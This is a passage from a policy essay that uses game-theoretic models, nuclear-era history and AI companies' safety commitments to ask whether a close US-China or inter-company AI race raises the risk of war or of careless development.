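Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analysed a version in which the states go on dividing a prize forever and a war destroys a fraction *d* of its value. If they care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks when

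Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. The starting odds drop out completely. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, any jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A rise from 45% to 50% still doesn't lead to war, but a rise from 50% to 90% does, even though the rivals start out exactly equal.

Powell's model supports Waltz's condition that the balance must shift slowly. If the same 40-point rise came in ten steps of four points, no single step in the model would be large enough to cause a war, because the rising state could compensate its rival along the way.

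Equal states can also have a motive to strike pre-emptively. In another of Fearon's models, peace is impossible if the gap between a state's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when the other does is larger than the two states' summed costs of war. Suppose two identical states would each win 80% of the time by striking first and 20% of the time if the other did, and their summed costs were 40% of the value of what they were dividing. The gap is 60 percentage points, so neither could trust any agreement. If striking first gave only a 60% chance of winning, peace would be possible, but an agreement would have to give each state between 40% and 60% of the total. With no first-strike advantage, that range would widen to between 30% and 70%.

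Fearon doubts that the extreme case has ever occurred. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

### When nobody knows who will be first

The states in Powell's model know exactly when power will shift, but real governments have to guess. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) gave each state only a chance of getting a new weapon in each period. In their model, war can start when one state has the weapon or when neither does. Once both have it, power can't shift any further and they stay at peace.

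Before either state has the weapon, the danger of war depends on how unequal their chances of getting it are. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of winning a war if both or neither have the weapon, but a 90% chance if it alone has it. The expected change in state A's chance of winning is then 0.4 times the difference between its own chance of getting the weapon in the next period and its rival's. If both have a 20% chance of getting it, the expected change is zero and neither attacks. If A has a 10% chance and its rival 40%, A expects its chance of winning to fall by 12 percentage points and may prefer to fight before the race is over.

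This supports the case for near-simultaneous arrival, but one state usually gets the weapon first, if only by luck. Suppose that after a war each side loses a tenth of the prize in every later year, and that states value next year 90% as much as this year. With the same odds, the leader attacks if its rival's chance of getting the weapon in the next year is above about 11%.

In a close race, a leader that expects its rival to catch up within a year has more reason to attack than one that expects to be alone for decades. But a short lag also leaves less time to attack, since a government can't prepare a major war in two weeks. The most dangerous lag may be perhaps a year or a few years, when the leader can see its advantage ending and still has time to act. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has tested it.

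Bas and Coe think uncertainty about the next technology usually makes war less likely, because most inventions change the balance of power very little. The danger is greater when governments know which technology is coming and expect it to have a large effect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and assumes roughly these conditions.

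Bas and Coe's clearest example comes from New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets first to the northern Maori tribes, which then raided their southern neighbours. By some estimates, almost thirty years of fighting reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe call the raids preventive, because the northern tribes knew that the others would soon have muskets too. The northern tribes may also have attacked because they could win easily. The wars died down in the 1830s, when most tribes had muskets, although historians also credit exhaustion and the spread of Christianity.

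### When governments thought about striking

In June 1946 President Truman wrote the words "drop one on Stalin" in a note to himself about building up a stock of atomic bombs. His officials seriously discussed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched one. Many historians attribute this to the practical difficulties and risks. The United States had sent most of its army home, it had few bombs, it didn't know where the main Soviet nuclear sites were, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. Others think the United States held back because Americans would have found an unprovoked attack immoral.

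Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had plenty of time. They believed the Soviet bomb was most likely to come in 1953, so they had little reason to start a war in 1948, or even to prepare for one. When the United States rearmed after 1950, it took only about two years, so it could have done so earlier if it had seen the need. The Soviet Union had good reason to hide its progress, because the United States would have had the strongest motive to attack if it knew a test was weeks away.

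This explanation works less well after the Soviet test of August 1949. The Soviet arsenal stayed tiny for several more years, so the United States still had time to strike, and some officers wanted to. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week, and the air force suspended him. NSC-68, the policy paper behind Truman's rearmament, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because bombing alone probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender. By 1952 the United States was far better prepared and still didn't attack. The expected toll of a war and reluctance to start one must have mattered a great deal, whatever Washington had believed about when the Soviets would get the bomb.

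The prospect of a Chinese bomb worried President Kennedy more than its likely size would suggest. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department paper of April 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would hardly change the balance, since the American arsenal was so much larger, and that an attack would at best gain a few years. That September President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation, and China tested a month later. In the model's terms, *p*₂ was barely larger than *p*₁, and a war with China would have been damaging.

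By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver one. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island that March. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Moscow never attacked. China might have retaliated with a surviving bomb or two, or drawn Soviet forces into a long land war, and Washington gave no encouragement. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and they agreed to border talks, which may have been all Moscow wanted. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was bluffing.

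Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 because it might soon be able to build a nuclear bomb. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what ordinary power reactors need, but it had no bomb, and American intelligence agencies had said in March that it wasn't building one. Israel began bombing nuclear sites and killing commanders and scientists on 13 June, and American bombers hit three sites nine days later.

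Iran was also unusually weak. Israel had damaged its air defences the previous autumn and crippled Hezbollah, its strongest ally. Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel that June, far fewer than a nuclear-armed Iran could have killed. Unlike a war in the model, the attack didn't settle the dispute, because inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Bas and Coe note that a limited strike does less harm than a full war but may have to be repeated.

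In Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the attacker was much stronger and the target had no nuclear weapons. *Unfair Fights*, a study of rivals' nuclear programmes, found that preventive conflict was most likely when a dominant state faced a weak but rising one, and that rising states approaching or passing parity were "not particularly problematic". This finding can fit Powell's formula, in which the starting odds don't matter, because a state with a 10% chance of winning has much more room to rise than one with 50%, and attacking it usually brings smaller losses.

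The Six-Day War of 1967 may be an exception. Bas and Coe cite historians who think Israel struck Egypt partly because it feared an attack on its nuclear reactor at Dimona, at a time when neither country had a deliverable nuclear weapon. Other historians dispute this account, but if it is right, an unfinished nuclear race helped to start a war.

These cases are evidence about what states do when a rival is behind, mostly far behind, so none is a good test of near-equal arrival. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States, China was 19 years behind it, and Iran was decades behind Israel.

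### Counting wars between nuclear states

Researchers have tried to compensate for the shortage of cases by comparing thousands of pairs of states, year by year. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war and smaller military disputes were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war were much lower, as Waltz would have predicted.

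Rauchhaus's results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs, according to Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller's re-analysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). That difference was suspiciously large. Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis with the original data and code and traced the figure to a computational error. With methods they considered more suitable, pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

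That doesn't mean nuclear weapons have no effect, because there are very few cases to count. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* lists only two occasions when the forces of two nuclear states had fought each other: the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. India and Pakistan also exchanged air strikes in 2019 and fought for four days in May 2025. Only Kargil usually appears on lists of wars, and its death toll was close to the customary minimum of 1,000.

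Since 1949, pairs of nuclear states have existed for a combined total of roughly 1,500 years. If comparable pairs without nuclear weapons had a 0.1% chance of war each year, we would expect about 1.5 wars over that total, with a 22% chance of none. A record of one war, or even none, would then be weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevented any. If the chance without nuclear weapons were 1% a year, the same record would be much stronger evidence. The 1% figure is more plausible for bitter enemies, but nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

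States also don't get nuclear weapons at random. Britain and France are both nuclear powers and at peace, but they would be at peace without the weapons. Bell and Miller point out that most nuclear states are far apart and that even a conventional war between great powers is very destructive. A state with dangerous neighbours has more reason to build a bomb, so if it later fights them, researchers making a simple comparison may conclude that the bomb caused a conflict that began before it. They can reduce these selection effects by comparing the same pair of states before and after it acquired nuclear weapons, but then they have even fewer cases.

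The results for one-sided pairs have also changed. Bell and Miller found that such pairs had more minor clashes but not more wars, apparently because new nuclear states widened their interests and quarrelled with countries they hadn't fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* found that this result depended on questionable ways of pooling very different pairs of states. Its re-analysis didn't reliably show that nuclear states started more fights, but it did show that other states attacked them less often. That supports deterrence, but a state can have this protection whether it got its weapons before, at the same time as or after its rival.

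Evidence on small wars is also mixed. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) compared pairs of nuclear states in which neither side had a reason to strike first with pairs in which at least one did. Military disputes were 950% more likely, or more than ten times as likely, in the first group, where the nuclear balance was stable. Bell and Miller found little sign of this stability-instability paradox once they accounted for how often a pair had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. The two studies make different comparisons, so both could be right.

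Studies that count only direct conflicts may also be misleading, because governments can fight indirectly by arming or paying other people's armies, as both superpowers did in Angola. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added these indirect conflicts to the data and found them significantly more likely between two nuclear states.

### Do arms races end in war?

Arms races offer more cases, most of them from before nuclear weapons. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 others. Few findings about war are that clear-cut, and other researchers were soon suspicious.

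Paul Diehl and other critics objected that Wallace never published his measure of an arms race, and that it probably counted some cases in which only one state was building up. He also split the two world wars into many separate pairs of enemies, so those two wars supplied most of his evidence. When Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with a different measure, the relationship between arms races and war nearly disappeared. Susan Sample later tried several measures and sets of disputes, and mostly found a real but smaller effect.

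| Data | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The share of arms races that ended in war is almost the same in both studies, but Diehl had only 13 arms races, so one war more or fewer would have moved his figure by about eight percentage points. In Sample's data, 14 wars followed arms races, compared with the 6.4 expected if the two were unrelated. A gap that large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

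These findings don't prove that arms races cause wars. States build up weapons when they already expect trouble, so a quarrel over territory, for example, could produce both the arms race and the war. The samples also contain only disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened two states into avoiding confrontation, which is the outcome supporters of armed balance hope for. Still, no row shows disputes ending more peacefully after both sides had armed. Roughly three-quarters of the arms races in the last three rows didn't end in war, and most wars began without an arms race.

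An arms race also differs from near-simultaneous arrival, because two states can both build up their arsenals while one stays far ahead, or get a new weapon in the same year without building many. The figures are a reason to worry about what close rivals do next, particularly if each responds to the other's new weapon by building more.

### How much support for parity?

Waltz's argument is strongest for the period after both rivals have secure weapons. The best-known preventive strikes on nuclear programmes hit states that couldn't retaliate in kind, states seem to attack nuclear powers less often than non-nuclear ones, and the superpowers were hostile for forty years without fighting each other directly. The superpower example probably persuades more people than the statistical studies do, but it is a single case.

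The evidence is much thinner for the period in which the weapons arrive. No study has compared wars after short gaps between rivals' acquisitions with wars after long ones. In the models, near-simultaneous arrival makes war less likely if both sides expect to stay level and neither gains much by striking first. Otherwise, rivals that are equal today may have as much reason to fight as unequal ones.

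Two-sided models also leave out third parties. In *Strategic stability in a new era*, Krepinevich argues that when two of three nuclear powers are already fighting, the third may fear being slow to respond, which could tempt it to strike early. America, Russia and China could each have that fear even if they were roughly equal.

There is even less evidence that a long lead is safe in itself. Governments have most often used force against weak states that seemed likely to catch up, so a leader that holds its rival back for ten years and then can no longer do so may face the largest and most sudden shift in power. A leader that could hold its rival back permanently would have no motive for preventive war, though the rival might. Near-equal arrival therefore looks somewhat safer than a long lead that is about to end, but there is no good evidence that it is safer than a lead both sides expect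 to last.

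## Whether a close race makes each side take greater risks

Close rivals may seriously harm each other without going to war, because states in a hurry can have accidents. Supporters of a long lead and supporters of restraint both expect a close race to make developers careless. Several theorists have modelled this idea, but in some of their models a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

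### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

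A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

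- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is better when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win by setting its own just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for losing. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can be completely safe. The follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.4 to win, and winning would then be worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets by losing to a safe leader.

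The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the leader is still careless because the follower could overtake it. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, and halving the enmity instead would have the same effect. The formula therefore gives as much reason to reconcile the rivals as to lengthen the lead.

Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 that everyone can see, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

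### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could make the race more dangerous. The table shows the average chance of disaster that their formulas give for two teams. Each team's capability ranges from 0 to μ, so a larger μ means capability matters more compared with cutting corners.

| μ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
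|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but governments can hardly avoid learning something about their own programmes, so it is more practical to compare the last two columns. Which of the two is safer depends on the numbers. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, whereas when both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if its rival is close.

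Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a similar model of two states but allowed for luck. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

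Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety then does more to improve a state's odds of winning. They also found races safer when capabilities are public than when they are secret, unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once *m*, which measures decisiveness, rises above 6.

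Openness leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners if they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the state with the highest score always wins, so a state that is only slightly behind can be certain of winning by giving up slightly more safety. If luck matters, the same sacrifice improves its odds only a little, so close rivals have less reason to make it. As *m* becomes very large, the newer model gives the same result as the older one, including the formula Δ/*e*. The two models differ mainly in how predictable they assume research is.

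Research probably becomes more predictable as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940 physicists didn't know how much uranium a bomb needed, and they were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast their progress much better, and they were spending heavily in secret. Openness may therefore help most in the early years of development and become risky near the end.

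Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This shows that false beliefs about a gap can speed up a race. It is little evidence about safety, since a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

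### Who tries hardest

Vally Koubi studied how much effort states make at different points in a race. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) uses the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, which could have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less useful. In the basic version of its model, the trailing state spends more on research than the leader. But in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, Koubi (1998) found that the leader spends more. In the 1998 model, both states spend more when the laggard catches up, and countries tend to devote the most resources to a weapon when they are level.

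Rivals have the most reason to increase their effort when they are level. In the formula with luck, the benefit of a small improvement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the state's chance of winning. That product is 0.25 in an even race and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance, so the same improvement is worth nearly three times as much in the even race. A state that is behind may still spend more than the leader if it thinks losing would be terrible.

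A frightened government can fund more research and more safety work at the same time, so more effort doesn't necessarily mean more danger. The two conflict only when they compete for something money can't quickly buy, such as experienced scientists or time, which is usually the scarcest resource in a close race.

### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues value a disaster at 0 for every team, which counts the harm racers do to each other but not the harm to anyone else. If both racers also cared about outsiders, so that a disaster was worth −*h* to them, the same algebra would give a safety level of Δ(1 + *h*)/*e*, where Δ is the lead and *e* is the enmity. With *h* at 1, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Governments that ignore outsiders choose the lower level, and people outside the race bear part of the risk.

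In the basic models, each state also chooses its safety level only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe let states learn over time and wait until they understand a technology better. The danger of a close race then depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a close race is riskier. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version while it is still behind, and the risk falls once it catches up.

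This is a serious objection to relying on Δ/*e*. A state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of winning without taking large risks, while one that is slightly behind may be able to win only by taking them. Keeping a capable rival slightly behind could therefore be the worst policy.

The loser of the race may also run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues analyse a case in which neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. If μ is 1.44, enmity is 0.9 and the highest score always wins, the chance of disaster is 20% when only the winner's precautions matter and 56% when the loser's matter equally. Each state takes less care in the second case because its own precautions provide only half of the protection.

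Spying could raise or lower the risk. A spy who only reports the rival's progress makes capabilities more public, which helps unless the race is highly decisive. A spy who steals the research itself shortens the lead. If theft cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.3, with enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety would drop from 1 to 0.6. Stolen safety methods would do some good, but spies usually have orders to look for other things.

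A laggard that copies the leader's finished work also stays close behind, which reduces the lead, Δ. But if it expects to have its own copy within months, losing matters less to it, so enmity, *e*, falls too. If the lead stayed at 0.2, a drop in enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The overall effect depends on whether Δ or *e* falls proportionally more. A copy may also lack the original's safeguards, so the laggard's carelessness could matter even after it has lost the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader deliberately share its knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint.

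Some precautions make a project faster by preventing serious accidents, which can destroy equipment and kill the people who know how to use it. In all the safety models, however, precautions only slow a project down. Rivals in a race have no reason to drop the precautions that save time, although managers under pressure may not recognise them.

### Accidents in the nuclear race

In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues' calculations made this look extremely unlikely, but some physicists were still nervous at the first test in July 1945. Shulman and Armstrong, in an early paper on AI arms races, note that the calculations before the test were informal and that scientists did a more formal analysis only afterwards. They conclude that the episode is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon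 to avoid a larger risk, because the scientists thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere was tiny.

The Trinity test is also weak evidence about close races. Fear of a German bomb had driven the Manhattan Project, but the German programme had made little progress, so the two countries weren't close rivals. A government's beliefs about its lead can affect its decisions more than the lead itself. The Americans also carried on at full speed after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

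American designers expected the bomb in the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September.

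Haste probably doesn't explain the mistake about lithium. The designers didn't know there was a problem to look for, and a slower programme might have missed it too. The decision to go ahead that morning is better evidence that haste added risk, because forecasters had reported the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable. Waiting for better weather would have delayed the test by days. After the accident, commanders greatly enlarged the danger zone and exploded another bomb within four weeks.

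Other accidents have a clearer connection with deadlines:

- Early in 1949 the first Soviet plutonium reactor developed leaks. Uranium was scarce, so managers had workers remove and sort the radioactive fuel for reuse, and many received heavy doses.
- In October 1957 a British reactor at Windscale caught fire. Britain was using it to make material for a hydrogen bomb, which it wanted before an international test ban could stop it.
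- In October 1960 a new Soviet long-range missile exploded on its launch pad. Its commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had kept people working around the fuelled rocket to avoid a delay. He died along with dozens of others.

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in 1949 and 1960, and Britain was behind both in 1957. These cases are more consistent with capable states taking greater risks when they are behind than with a simple rule that the smallest gap is the most dangerous. At Windscale, the pressure came as much from a possible agreement as from a rival.

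A state can take greater risks because it wrongly believes a rival is still competing. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, partly because officials suspected the Americans of cheating. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

We can't tell from these accidents how much competition added to the danger. Every early nuclear programme was rushed in some way, so there is no unhurried one to compare them with. Scientists also understood radiation less well than they do now, and secrecy kept outsiders from pointing out problems. I still think haste probably mattered in 1949 and 1960, because in both cases people chose a dangerous procedure to save time.

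### What AI companies promise, and when

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to weaken its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

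The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one badly protected model, so a second may add little risk. But every additional careless company adds to the risk of losing control of a system. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore rule out weaker safeguards against loss of control, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

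OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor sets a minimum for its safeguards, but the least careful company determines how low that minimum is. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and it seems to have made no such announcement as of December 2026.

Anthropic changed its promises more. It had committed to pausing development if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

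The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes some promises depend on competitors. Two of the promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
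| All competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety | To delay as needed until it at least matches their protection |
| A competitor has a better safeguard, for models of any capability, that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In other situations Anthropic can still pause but doesn't promise to. The first row closely resembles the formula Δ/*e*, since the company commits to full caution only while it has a comfortable lead.

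Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, but says this situation "has not yet arisen". So the company gave up its promise because of a problem it expected but had not yet faced. That is good evidence that competition changes what companies are willing to promise. It doesn't establish that Anthropic has released a less safe model as a result, and the company's six-week training delay in November is evidence against that.

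### Companies and countries

When Anthropic changed its policy, its closest competitors were American. The change is therefore better evidence about rivalry between companies than about rivalry with China, and the two differ in ways that matter for the models. A company that loses a race may lose customers and investors, while a state may fear for its independence, so enmity is probably higher between states. A government can also impose the same precautions on all its companies, but no one can impose them on both the United States and China.

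The type of government may also affect how much risk each side takes. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may be less concerned about a disaster than democracies. In their model, a democracy therefore takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Their evidence is that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war, but this caution may not carry over to research.

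But leading companies in the same country are often much closer together than the countries are. Suppose that dropping every precaution would save a developer ten months. A seven-month American lead over China is a Δ of 0.7, which allows a safety level of 0.7 when enmity is 1. If the leading American company is only one month ahead of the next, its Δ is 0.1, which allows a safety level of only 0.5 even when enmity is just 0.2.

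In this example, doubling the lead over China to 14 months would remove all international pressure but leave the company's safety at 0.5. A law requiring every American company to take the same precautions would raise the company's safety to 0.7 without lengthening the lead.

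## Whether a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive

The safety models treat a lead as a fixed distance. In AI a lead may grow, because companies can use their best models to develop better ones. American physicists could not use the first atomic bombs to develop the next ones. If AI helps enough with its own development, a seven-month lag could grow into a gap that would once have taken years to open.

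### How a seven-month lead could grow

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. With 10,000 copies, its owner would have the equivalent of a million researchers who never sleep. They suppose that progress speeds up only tenfold, which would still fit ten years of AI development into one.

A million extra researchers might make research only modestly faster because AI can't speed up every part of the work. If a share *u* of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, research as a whole can't become more than 1/*u* times as fast. To reach ten times the old speed, companies would have to get *u* down to 10% or less.

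The table below shows what different speeds would do to a seven-month lead. It rests on three assumptions:

- China is seven months behind on the day American research speeds up.
- From then on, American research runs at a constant multiple of its former speed.
- Chinese research keeps its old speed for seven months, until Chinese models match the American models of that day. It then gets either the same speed-up or none.

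An "old month" is the progress that American companies used to make in one month.

| Speed of American research | Gap after a year if China also speeds up | Gap after a year if China doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 7 old months | 7 old months |
| 3 times as fast | 21 old months | 31 old months |
| 10 times as fast | 70 old months | 115 old months |

If China also speeds up, it stays exactly seven months behind by the calendar. Testers who compare release dates would see no change, but at ten times the earlier pace, seven months would bring as much progress as nearly six years did before. AISI's December finding that the gap had "broadly held" is therefore compatible with a growing gap in ability.

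The speed-up might also run out. Suppose American research goes ten times as fast for three months, uses up the easy improvements and returns to its normal pace. The American lead, measured in months of research at that normal pace, grows from seven to 34. China begins the same speed-up in month seven, and by month ten the lead is back to seven. The United States holds the full 34-month lead for only four months.

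Copying would also narrow the gap. If China took 40% of its progress from American work, and that part sped up as soon as American progress did, the largest gap in the table would fall from 115 months of progress at the old pace to about 72.

### How much faster research might become

Nobody knows which row of the table will prove closest to the truth. Rendall and colleagues think the feedback may already have begun, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect a century of technological progress in a decade if companies keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down.

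They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This forecast covers technology in general, and only the period after AI has overtaken people, so it is weak evidence about the speed of AI research before then.

Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change the economy. Those steps would delay new factories more than new software, so AI research could speed up well before other technology does, though a tenfold speed-up is still a guess.

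### From a better model to a disarmed rival

Even a huge lead in AI can be decisive only if it becomes a military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape that fear too. They suggest AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. They also see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research, so the decisive weapon could be one nobody has thought of yet.

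Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection gives reasons to doubt each of the known routes.

An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's submarines and mobile missiles at about the same time. AI could help by combining readings from many kinds of sensor, but Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks this problem may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. But an attacker might find the particular submarines at sea that week without a general method for finding them, and a country with a small fleet may have very few.

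Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and a state can deliver bombs by other means. Russia has already reacted to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that the Strategic Defense Initiative was expensive and left attackers with the advantage.

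A state can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattacks by keeping them physically separate from outside networks (air-gapping). An attack that got through would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the systems, though he thinks a state in that position would have more serious problems than the security of its missiles.

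He also thinks cyber weapons could make both sides more cautious. A general who can't rule out that the enemy has broken into his systems has less confidence in any complicated operation. But if only one side could break into the other's systems, its ordinary forces might gain a large advantage for a time.

AI might design a weapon in a week, but a state would still have to set up factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train people to use it. Suppose the United States designs a network of ocean sensors today and needs three years to build it. Seven months later, China can use its own models to work out the same design and its weaknesses, which leaves it 29 months to prepare. If automated factories cut the building time to six months, the network would be ready before China had caught up. A lead of a few months therefore matters most for weapons that a state can field within that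 time, such as software, which needs no factory.

Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that this will depend more on politics and organisation than on the AI. China already has much more industry to improve.

A lead could still matter a great deal in a smaller war. If China were ahead, better targeting might help it disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon expects AI to generally help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. But he notes that defenders need time to adapt, and a few months' warning might not be enough.

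Rendall and colleagues object to how Fearon deals with superintelligence. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something we can't yet conceive of, and prefers to consider what it couldn't do, such as predict which route a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They also quote the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think an artificial superintelligence would have powers people once ascribed to gods.

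This is a fair reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. But it gives no reason to think seven months would be enough, and anyone who accepts it should worry at least as much about whether the leader could control its own system.

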